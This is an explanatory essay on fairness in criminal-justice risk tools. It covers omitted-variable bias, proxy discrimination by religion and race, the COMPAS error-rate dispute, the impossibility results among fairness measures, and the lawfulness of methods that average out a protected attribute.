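The model therefore adds 12 points for living in the district, although no judge considered where anyone lived. Multiplying the judges' bias by the difference in membership gives the same answer more quickly: 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.12.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, an error in a model's weights that comes from leaving out something that matters. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the formula for a linear regression with one permitted input, *x*, and one omitted attribute, *s*:

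Δ = β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

Here Δ is the extra weight on *x*, and β is the effect of *s* on the outcome. The covariance Cov(x, s) measures how much *x* and *s* vary together, and the variance Var(x) measures how much *x* varies. The extra weight equals the effect of the missing attribute *s* times the average change in *s* when the permitted input *x* goes up by one.

In the example, *x* is 1 for people in the district and 0 for everyone else, and *s* is 1 for members of the religion. If a share *d* of all defendants live in the district, then:

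- Var(x) = d(1 − d)
- Cov(x, s) = d(1 − d) × (0.70 − 0.10)

Dividing the second by the first gives 0.60, whatever the size of the district. Since β is 0.20, Δ is 0.12. Δ would be zero only if the judges had treated both groups alike, or if members made up the same share of defendants everywhere. Collecting more cases would not reduce the bias, because it does not come from having too few.

The table shows what the blind model does to each kind of defendant.

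| Invented figures | Judges refused bail to | Model predicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Member, in the district | 60% | 54% |
| Non-member, in the district | 40% | 54% |
| Member, elsewhere | 60% | 42% |
| Non-member, elsewhere | 40% | 42% |

Blinding here gives two neighbours of different religions the same forecast, but non-members in the district get a forecast 14 points higher than the rate at which judges refused them bail. If the district supplies 20% of all defendants, the average forecast is 49.6% for members and 42.9% for everyone else, so 6.7 points of the original 20-point gap remain. That remaining gap comes from one crude proxy, the district. A model that also had names, relatives and charges could recover more of the original gap.

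Žliobaitė gives a similar invented example about pay. Salaries rise by 100 for each year of education, and immigrants get 500 less than natives with the same schooling. A model trained without ethnicity values each year of education at 128, which penalises immigrants because they tend to have less of it. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the original salaries, 333 in the model's recommendations, and 260 if only education counts. Leaving out ethnicity still left 73 of the 500 that was due to prejudice, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But the model's recommendations are less discriminatory than the salaries it was trained on, so the example doesn't quite support Žliobaitė's conclusion that leaving the attribute out is likely to "amplify discrimination".

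The formula also suggests a test for proxies. An auditor trains the model with and without the attribute, then compares the weight on the suspect input. In the bail example, the district's weight would fall from 12 points to zero once religion was included. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) explains that this test can mislead when the attribute and the suspect input predict the outcome equally well. One common kind of regression then splits the weight evenly between them, and another may give nearly all of it to either one. The auditor then needs outside knowledge to decide which one is the proxy.

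### Conduct or treatment

A model would learn the 20-point gap in the same way in both invented cases, but sex predicted what the defendants did, while religion predicted what the judges did. Including sex would therefore make the scores more accurate for women. Including religion would restore the full effect of the judges' prejudice, with a forecast of 60% for members and 40% for everyone else. Those forecasts would be more accurate only as predictions of biased rulings. If a developer removed religion from that model and reported a loss of accuracy, the loss would mostly reflect that the model had become worse at copying the bias.

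A developer can't determine which case applies from the training data alone. Rearrest is the hardest outcome to interpret because it also depends on the police. Some of the PCRA's gap between men and women may come from police focusing more on men. But the gap was widest for violent crime, which police have less freedom to ignore than minor offences, so policing is unlikely to explain all of it.

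Sometimes an attribute does not improve predictions once the rest of the case is known. In *Racial Equity in Sentencing*, Klein, Turner and Petersilia (1988) studied 11,553 people convicted in California in 1980 of assault, robbery, burglary, theft, forgery or drug crimes. They used details of the defendant, the crime and the handling of the case to predict whether the judge chose prison or probation, and their predictions were correct about 80% of the time. Adding race did not improve them. β was close to zero, so leaving race out of this model would not have reduced its accuracy and would have left little bias for proxies to pick up. The study could still have missed earlier bias, because if police or prosecutors had treated Black defendants more harshly, those defendants' charges and criminal records would already reflect it.

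### The cost of leaving out race

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) used 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a court released a Black or white man before trial. They predicted missed court dates from age, charge, criminal record, earlier missed dates and the average income of the county of arrest, first with race and then without it. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than otherwise similar white defendants.

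| New York City cases | With race | Without race |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variation in missed court dates explained | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Effect of being ten years older | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Effect of a drink-driving charge | −6.4 points | −7.2 points |
| Black share of those released, at a 50% release rate | 63.6% | 69.5% |

Leaving race out reduced explained variation by only 0.2 percentage points, though neither model explained much. The middle rows show omitted-variable bias in real data. Drink-driving charges were more common among the white defendants (12%) than among the Black ones (4%). Without race, the model gave defendants with such a charge an extra 0.8 points of credit, partly because they were more likely to be white.

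In Yang and Dobbie's model, the inputs were weak proxies for race, together explaining only 8.5% of its variation. Yang and Dobbie describe the inputs of commonly used tools as highly correlated with race, but in a sample this large, even a weak association is statistically significant. A model that used names and street addresses would have much stronger proxies.

The last row of the table matters most for defendants. Yang and Dobbie simulated a court that released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black men made up 76% of the sample, but 63.6% of those released if the model used race and 69.5% if it did not. Using race would have meant nearly 7,800 fewer releases of Black men across the sample, but it also gave the lowest rate of missed court dates. Leaving an attribute out protects a group that has worse outcomes than others with similar records, such as these Black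 defendants, who missed court more often. It harms a group that has better outcomes, such as the women assessed with the PCRA, who reoffended less often.

A tool can also overpredict reoffending for some minorities and underpredict it for others. The federal prison tool PATTERN leaves out race. According to Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022), it overpredicted reoffending for some racial groups but, relative to white prisoners, underpredicted general reoffending among Native American men by 12% to 15% and violent reoffending among Black men by 4% to 5%. Adding race to correct these errors would lower some groups' scores and raise others'.

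Although the PCRA leaves out race, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts reports that a given score meant essentially the same chance of rearrest for both groups in a test on 34,794 Black and white offenders. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and about 69% of that difference came from the section on criminal history.

In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism* (2020), Skeem and Lowenkamp compared three ways of handling race when predicting arrests for violent crime. They used a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. One approach included race, another left it out, and a third also tried to remove its effects. All the algorithms had an AUC of 0.71 or 0.72, so they ranked people about equally well, but the correlation between score and race ranged from zero to 0.21. A designer could therefore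 remove that correlation with almost no loss of ranking accuracy.

The blind versions were not best on every measure. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that including race could give the best calibration and the least imbalance in error rates. A score can also come to mean different things for different groups while the AUC stays the same, as happened for men and women with the PCRA, so reporting only the AUC would hide the difference.

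### The cost of leaving out everything correlated with race

If proxies carry part of an attribute's effect, one answer is to remove the proxies too. Petersilia and Turner (1985), in *Guideline-Based Justice*, examined how that would affect sentencing and parole guidelines in California. They had data on about 16,500 people convicted of felonies and tested predictions of reoffending on 511 probationers and 511 prison inmates. They first used every factor in the database and then only those with no statistical correlation with race.

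Two years later, Petersilia and Turner reported that even with every factor included, predictions of rearrest were seldom more than 20% better than chance. The factors unrelated to race gave an improvement of 3% to 9%, and those correlated with race added another 5% to 12%. Taking the middle of each range, leaving out the correlated factors would give up almost 60% of the improvement over chance. Petersilia and Turner concluded that guidelines could not omit these factors unless society was willing to treat serious offenders less severely because many of them were Black. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the factors measure how serious an offender is. If some of them partly measure how closely the police watched a neighbourhood, omitting them would correct for that difference in policing as well as reduce accuracy.

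Gottfredson and Jarjoura (1996), in *Race, Gender, and Guidelines-Based Decision Making*, argued that ignoring a suspect predictor does not remove its effects, and that eliminating everything correlated with it would make a practical tool useless. Such a rule would exclude almost every input. Even knowing that a police report came from Idaho rather than Mississippi changes the odds on the arrested person's race, as Walia and colleagues point out. The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose an intermediate method that they say removes proxy effects but keeps more accuracy than banning the correlated inputs.

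### An argument against blinding in principle

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that blinding an algorithm to race is misguided. They say that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, but not the prediction itself. In their view, an institution should make the most accurate forecast it can, with race included, and then set a different threshold for each group if it wants a fairer result.

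Their evidence is a simulation of college admissions. According to Inside Higher Ed, it used data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, and the goal was to admit the students most likely to earn high grades. When race was included, the college could admit a fairer mix of students who would also do better.

American courts would probably block the second step of the argument, setting a different threshold for each race. Separate thresholds would have to survive strict scrutiny, and they would also reduce accuracy. If a bail court took only the first step and let the tool use race, it would probably release fewer Black defendants than it would with a blind tool, judging by the New York figures. Kleinberg and his co-authors are right that blinding discards information that could help a disadvantaged group, but whether it would help depends on how the court is allowed to use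 it.

### How much accuracy could religion add?

The studies above compare defendants by race, sex or age. They do not measure whether religion predicts missed court dates or reoffending, so they cannot show how much accuracy a court would lose by leaving religion out. The results for race are a poor substitute, because religious groups differ from one another in different ways, and in different places, than racial groups do.

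A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. In a linear model, an attribute that is unrelated to the other inputs increases the explained share of variation by:

gap² × share × (1 − share) / [rate × (1 − rate)]

The gap is the difference in outcomes between the group and similar people outside it, the share is the fraction of defendants who belong to the group, and the rate is how often the outcome occurs overall. For race in New York, the formula gives about 0.2 percentage points, which matches Yang and Dobbie's finding.

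Suppose, using invented figures, that 15% of all defendants miss court, and that one religion's members make up 15% of defendants and miss court five percentage points more often than similar people of other faiths. Including religion would then explain an extra 0.25% of the variation in who misses court. A court that ignored religion would therefore lose almost no overall accuracy, even though five points is a noticeable difference. A score that left religion out would understate each member's risk by about four points.

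The same formula gives a much larger figure for the biased judges in the district example, where religion would explain about 2.8% of the variation in rulings. A developer who finds that religion greatly improves a model for predicting judgments should therefore suspect bias in the rulings before concluding that religion has any bearing on risk.

### Why accuracy may not justify using a group average

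Even if including religion made a score clearly more accurate, many people would still object, as Starr does about sex, to judging a defendant by a group average. Eric Holder, as US attorney general, raised a similar objection to using education and neighbourhood, warning that sentences based on such factors "may exacerbate unwarranted and unjust disparities". In a 1986 passage quoted by Yang and Dobbie, the criminologist Mark Moore grouped religion with race and political beliefs as traits "specially protected against being used by criminal justice officials".

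One reply is that a blind score also uses group averages. In the first example, the woman's score was 46% because most people with her record were men. Any statistical score is based on the past conduct of similar people, so leaving out sex only changes who counts as similar.

That reply is persuasive for bail, where the court is forecasting conduct anyway. It is weaker for sentencing, where the judge must also consider blame, which doesn't depend on a person's sex or religion. Richard Frase and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015, which Palo Alto University quotes. It would allow women lighter sanctions that reflect their lower risk, as long as men's sanctions remain proportionate to their offences and prior convictions. Nobody would be punished more than they deserve, but a man would still serve longer than a woman with an identical record.

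People may see some attributes as more acceptable than others. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with human participants and concludes that a fairness test should consider age and sex, but not race, when deciding whether two defendants are similar. The conclusion covers only those three attributes, not religion.

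Another objection to using religion does not depend on how accurate the score is. The legal scholars Alexander and Cole, whom *What is Proxy Discrimination?* discusses, argue that the law forbids even statistically sound discrimination partly because the open use of a sensitive attribute reinforces hostile attitudes. A court form that added a point for being Muslim would insult every Muslim who heard about it, including those who had never been arrested. A weight on a district would be much less visible, even if it raised many of the same people's scores. Leaving religion out could therefore satisfy someone who objects mainly to the insult, but not someone who objects to Muslims spending more time in jail, because the district's weight might still keep them there.

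## Why can one score not satisfy every measure of fairness?

If two groups reoffend at different rates and a risk tool makes mistakes, its risk labels cannot be equally reliable for both groups while its error rates are also equal. The conflict is arithmetic, so a developer cannot remove it by collecting more cases or dropping an input. This conflict explains much of the dispute over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants. It applies to religious groups too, but nobody can say which group would suffer more of the errors without knowing how often each group reoffends.

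### The dispute over COMPAS

The dispute began with *Machine Bias*, an article by the journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016). It described two people whom Florida police had arrested over thefts worth about $80 each. COMPAS gave a score of 8 out of 10 to an 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft.

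The journalists also analyzed thousands of scores from Broward County, Florida, using a method described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They took people scored before trial in 2013 or 2014, treated a score of 5 or more as high risk, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
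|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those labelled high risk | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that the fairer test was predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. On that measure the two groups were close, at 63% and 59%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS roughly passed Northpointe's test and failed ProPublica's, so both sides had described the same data correctly.

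### Age, secrecy and faulty data

ProPublica also found, in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that this regression was invalid because it assumed a linear relationship between age and score. When they tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, they found that the relationship did not seem to be linear, although the company's documentation implies that it is.

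That criticism does not quite fit ProPublica's published regression, which sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). But broad bands cause a similar problem, because the regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Black defendants in the data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants, so some of the apparent effect of race could still be an effect of age.

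Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. Age alone therefore produced gaps roughly half the size of those in COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are known. Their evidence is indirect, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which are the most likely proxies for race.

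Rudin and colleagues objected mainly to the secrecy of COMPAS. It uses up to 137 items of information, and a clerk can mistype any of them. One man in the data had 40 earlier charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but received the lowest possible score for violence. The researchers suspected data errors in cases like this but couldn't confirm them without the formula. They would replace COMPAS with a simple public model, which they say would predict just as well.

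ProPublica dropped people from its data if it could follow them for less than two years, but kept those who had already been arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The false positive rates hardly change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest.

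### Deriving the conflict

Chouldechova's identity shows why Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's pull apart. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value of a high-risk label, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. For a group of *N* people:

1. The number who reoffend is *pN*. The tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk.
2. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 0.6, that is two wrong labels for every three correct ones.
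3. The number of wrong high-risk labels is therefore *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first fraction differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for two invented groups of 600, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

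| Invented figures | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 195 | 117 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 130 | 78 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 420 |
| **False positive rate** | 130 of 300 = 0.43 | 78 of 420 = 0.19 |

A "high risk" label is equally likely to be correct in either group, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are more than twice as likely as those in the second to be labeled high risk.

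The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much base rates contribute to the COMPAS figures. If Black defendants in Broward County had had the white base rate, with the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 45%, compared with 23% for white defendants. A real change in the base rate would probably change the PPV and FNR too, but the calculation suggests that most of the gap in false positives comes from the gap in recorded arrests.

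### The two exceptions

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors, proves the same for scores on a scale. No tool can predict human conduct perfectly, so in practice the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal.

Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but do not guarantee them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend and that a court detains anyone with a risk of 40% or more. Everyone in the first group has a risk of 30%, so the court detains none of them. In the second group, half have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%. The court detains the riskier half, which includes 36% of the people in the group who would not have reoffended. The false positive rates are therefore 0% and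 36%, although the scores are accurate and the base rates are equal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) concludes from cases like this that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination.

Demographic parity does not offer a way out. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can combine any two of parity, equal error rates and calibration. Parity conflicts with calibration because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages cannot match. It conflicts with equal error rates for a different reason. The share of a group labelled high risk is

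*p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If a tool has a false negative rate of 0.35 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, it labels 42.5% of people high risk in a group where half reoffend and 33.5% in a group where 30% do. With equal error rates, these shares could match only if the tool labelled reoffenders high risk at the same rate as everyone else, which would make it useless for predicting who will reoffend.

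Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite set of such measures is enough to show that a tool is fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a tool can pass every test in the set and fail another one. Approximate fairness is still possible, but achieving it reduces predictive power more when the gap in base rates is wider.

### Which measure to give up

Chouldechova sets out three choices for a designer when base rates are unequal. The designer can keep predictive values equal and equalise either false positive rates or false negative rates, or let predictive values differ and equalise both error rates. In Broward County, keeping predictive values equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would have meant COMPAS missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

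Chouldechova prefers the third choice in at least some cases, because allowing even a small difference in predictive value leaves much more room to balance the errors. But the same label then stands for different risks. In an invented parole example by Berk and colleagues, the tool makes each kind of error 40% of the time for both men and women, but men fail on parole more often. Among those it predicts will fail, 60% of the women and 75% of the men do. A parole board that read the label the same way for both would be too hard on the women.

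Unequal false positive rates matter most when a label leads directly to punishment. If a hypothetical policy added 12 months to the sentence of everyone labelled high risk, Black defendants who were never going to be arrested again would get an average of 5.4 extra months at the Broward error rates, and their white counterparts would get 2.8. If the label led to a place on a job-training scheme instead, the same gap might favour Black defendants.

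Calibration is not a safe fallback either. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races 20% reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a score above 30%. He uses criminal records to score Black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are jailed. A developer could do this by accident, for example by using detailed police records for one religious community and only the district for another.

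### What equalising costs in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward to estimate how much more violent crime would result from equalizing treatment by group. They built their own model to predict arrests for violent crime, without race as an input, and simulated a court that detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold for everyone prevented the most violent crime. Under that rule, the court detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those with no later arrest for violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

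They then looked for the safest rule that satisfied each of three fairness conditions while still detaining 30%.

| What the rule equalises between races | Detainees the single threshold would have released | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

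For every 100 violent crimes committed by released defendants under the single threshold, there would be 109, 107 or 104 under the fairness rules. Crime rises because each rule releases some riskier people in one group and detains less risky people in the other. To equalise detention rates or false positive rates with the smallest rise in crime, a court would have to use a different threshold for each race, and American courts would review that practice under strict scrutiny.

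Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the single threshold on grounds of fairness as well as safety. A court decides how much crime prevention justifies detaining a person and applies that standard to everyone. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. They add that most violent offenders know their victims, so a minority community would bear much of the harm if courts released its riskier members. They accept that separate thresholds might be justified if detention does more damage in one community than in another, as Huq has argued it does for Black Americans.

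### Base rates that reflect policing

All these estimates count arrests, not crimes. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many offenders never appear in the data.

Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 24% and 15%. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as riskier, and a study that counts arrests will report that equal detention rates harm public safety. That apparent harm would come from the difference in policing, because both groups reoffend at the same rate.

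Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and they report that models like COMPAS add racial bias beyond what is already in the arrest data. In their analysis of COMPAS, constraints that made the predictions fairer did not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

They are right that a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests is not the same as a rise in crime. But they also acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, and without them nobody can show that the true base rates are equal either. The objection applies less to the estimates of 4% to 9% than to most, because they use arrests for violence, which Fogliato and colleagues did not find to be skewed against Black offenders. The objection is much stronger for a tool that predicts any new arrest, including one for drugs.

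A tool's error rates may also differ between groups by more than the groups' base rates require. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well, and the study found alternatives with smaller differences in error rates between groups. A developer who cites Chouldechova's identity to defend a large difference should therefore have to show that no equally accurate model has a smaller one.

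### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness, the rule that similar people should receive similar scores, does not use group rates. Its requirements depend on *d*, the chosen measure of how different two people are. If *d* is based only on criminal record, two defendants with the same record must get the same score, whatever their age or religion. If *d* also includes age, a 20-year-old may score higher than a 50-year-old with the same record.

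Individual fairness allows large gaps between groups. A tool that scored people on age alone would treat everyone of the same age identically, but it could still have a higher false positive rate for a group whose members are younger on average, as the age rule did in Broward County.

In a 2025 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked the public what *d* should include. They recruited US residents with a bachelor's degree through an online platform, and 234 passed the attention checks. Each participant saw the same 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two people in a pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one low risk and the other high risk for a violent offence. Participants said whether the difference was fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, while the other three groups also saw the defendants' race, age or sex.

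The reasoning was that people should object when defendants who are similar under a good measure of similarity get opposite labels. If participants accepted more of these differences when shown the defendants' race, that would count against including race in *d*.

| What participants saw | Differences they called fair |
|---|---:|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
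| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that *d* should take account of age and sex but ignore race. The ratings do not support that distinction, since they were no clearer for race than for age or sex. The conclusion depends instead on legal and policy arguments, such as the stricter review that American courts give to race. The written comments offer some support for taking account of age, because many participants said that a younger person could reasonably get a higher score. They offer less support for sex, since most of the 21 comments that mentioned it called the difference unfair. Only 17.5% of participants thought a model should use sex as an input, compared with 6% for race.

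One of the paper's arguments about race also applies to religion, which the experiment did not test. A tool might label a Muslim defendant high risk but not a Hindu defendant who is otherwise identical. If *d*, the measure of how different two defendants are, included religion, the pair could count as too different to compare, and the tool would pass the test. Leaving religion out of *d* ensures that the test catches the unequal treatment.

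### Applying the arithmetic to religion

The identity does not depend on race, so the fairness measures also conflict for any two religious groups with different base rates. The Broward figures cannot be applied to religious groups, because none of these studies measured reoffending by religion.

The missing base rates could greatly affect the gap in false positive rates. In an invented example, a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both Hindus and Muslims, and 20% of Hindu defendants reoffend, which gives Hindus a false positive rate of 11%. If 22% of Muslim defendants reoffend, the rate for Muslims is 12%, a gap few people would notice. If 40% reoffend, the rate for Muslims is 29%. If fewer Muslims than Hindus reoffend, Hindus have the higher false positive rate. Without the base rates, an auditor who found a gap in false positive rates could not tell how much of it any equally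 reliable tool would have produced.

The loss from equalising is just as uncertain. It depends on how risk is spread within each group and how many defendants belong to it. A separate threshold for a religion with 2% of defendants would change few decisions overall, whereas the Broward estimates concern two large groups.

In judgment prediction, the base rates come from the judges' decisions. Suppose again that judges refuse bail to 60% of Muslim applicants and 40% of Hindu applicants in otherwise similar cases. A model with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups would wrongly predict refusal for 45% of the Muslims who got bail and 20% of the Hindus who did. Unequal base rates make this gap unavoidable for any model with the same PPV and FNR for both groups. But the base rates here would differ only because judges had treated similar applicants differently, so the gap being unavoidable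 would not justify using the forecasts to decide who gets bail.

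## Which methods reduce the influence of proxies, and are they lawful?

Developers can reduce the influence of proxies in at least six ways, each with a drawback. Swapping or masking the names in case files is probably the easiest to defend in an American court, but it can give more weight to other proxies. Setting a different threshold for each group loses the least accuracy for a given reduction in disparity, but it is the hardest to defend. No court appears to have ruled on any of the six in a bail or sentencing case, and nearly all measurements of their effects concern race or sex.

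### Train with religion, then give everyone the average

A model that never sees religion shifts part of religion's effect onto inputs such as the district. A developer can prevent this by including religion in training, so that the model learns a separate weight for each. When the model scores a defendant, it uses the same mix of religions for everybody:

score(x) = Σ P(a) × f(x, a)

Here *x* is the defendant's file without religion, *f*(*x*, *a*) is the prediction for a defendant with that file in religious group *a*, and P(*a*) is the group's share of all defendants. The model predicts the outcome for the same file under each religion, then averages the predictions, weighting each by P(*a*).

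A blind model does the same calculation, except that it uses P(*a* | *x*), the group's share among people with the same file, in place of P(*a*). Living in a mostly Muslim district can therefore count against a defendant of any religion.

In the invented district example, judges refused bail to 60% of one religion's members and 40% of everyone else. Members made up 22% of all defendants, so the averaged score is the same inside the district and outside it:

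0.22 × 60% + 0.78 × 40% = 44.4%

With the averaged score, the weight on the district falls from 0.12 to zero, and so does the 6.7-point gap between the average forecasts for members and non-members. The score also becomes worse at predicting the judges, explaining none of the variation in their rulings, whereas the blind model explains 0.9% and religion would explain 2.8%. In this example, all the lost accuracy came from copying prejudice. Some of the prejudice still raises the scores overall, so non-members get a forecast of 44.4% although judges refused only 40% of them.

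The method fails when a proxy is nearly perfect. If everyone called Mohammad in the training data is Muslim, the model cannot separate judges' reactions to the name from their reactions to the religion. It will split the weight between the two more or less arbitrarily, and the averaging will not remove the share assigned to the name. A developer would have to remove such inputs first.

Averaging also does not correct a blind score that overstates women's risk. In the earlier example, averaging over sex gives 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 30% = 46%, the same as the blind score.

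### Yang and Dobbie's corrected models

Yang and Dobbie's study of New York City is the main test of this method on real defendants. Yang and Dobbie distinguish two ways race can affect a score. Race has a direct effect when the model uses it as an input, and a proxy effect when the model leaves it out and other inputs gain extra weight as a result.

An example with 50 Black and 50 white imaginary defendants shows how a criminal record can act as a proxy for race. Eight in ten of the Black defendants have a record, compared with three in ten of the white ones. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing court, and being Black adds 33.0. When the model leaves race out, a record adds 70.7 points. The extra 16.6 points are the proxy effect, and they fall mostly on Black defendants because more of them have records.

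One remedy would be to drop every input that correlates with race. In the New York data, every input they tested did, including age, charge and earlier missed court dates, so nothing would have been left to predict with. Yang and Dobbie therefore propose two other models:

- **Colorblinding inputs.** The developer trains the model with race, then gives every defendant the average value for race when scoring. This is the averaging method, which they adapted from Pope and Sydnor.
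- **Minorities as whites.** The developer trains the model on white defendants only, then applies the resulting weights to everyone. If police bias has distorted Black defendants' records, the model does not learn from them.

The table adds these two models to the New York simulation, in which a court released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Missed court, among those released |
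|---|---:|---:|
| Includes race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Averages race out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Leaving race out produced most of the change. Averaging it out added less than one percentage point, partly because the inputs were weak proxies for race.

Yang and Dobbie estimate that averaging race out would have released another 3,500 Black defendants citywide over five years, with 76 more failures to appear. Both figures look twice as high as they should be. They match the percentage differences multiplied by all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, but those percentages apply only to the half of defendants whom the court would release. The corrected figures would be about 1,700 and 38, and the trade-off would be unchanged.

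The white-only model was less dependable. If a court released 70% of defendants, it would release a slightly smaller share of Black defendants using the white-only model than using the blind model. Some of the white-only model's weights also differed greatly from those of the model that included race. A property charge raised the predicted risk by 2.6 points in the white-only model but lowered it by 1.3 points in the model that included race. Weights that fit white defendants may not work well for Black defendants.

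Neither model makes average scores equal across racial groups. If Black defendants have longer records, they will still score higher on average, and Yang and Dobbie do not regard that gap as unwarranted. They concede that policing may have inflated those records and say they know of no systematic way to correct for it. Their models also do not correct the outcome being predicted, which matters more for rearrest than for missed court dates.

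They knew of no court that used either model, but a draft sentencing tool in Pennsylvania came close. The state's sentencing commission reported in 2016 that it had controlled for race and county in its analysis and then left both out of the scale.

### Does using race in training violate equal protection?

Yang and Dobbie argue that both of their models fulfill the purpose of the Equal Protection Clause because each gives the same score to two defendants who differ only in race. A tool that excludes race as an input does this too, but its weights still carry information about race.

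They also argue that using race in training should not trigger strict scrutiny, because courts have allowed some government uses of race without it. A federal appeals court upheld police use of race in a suspect's description, and a district court upheld questions about race in the census. In a 1996 voting case, three Supreme Court justices wrote that strict scrutiny does not apply merely because lawmakers are conscious of race when they draw districts. Some scholars also think the Equal Protection Clause exists mainly to stop the state from keeping a disadvantaged group down. On that reading, removing a proxy effect that keeps more Black defendants in jail serves the clause's purpose.

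The employment case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives some further support. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial make-up of those who had passed, but it left employers room to consider race while designing a test to be fair to everyone. Training a model is more like designing a test than discarding its results.

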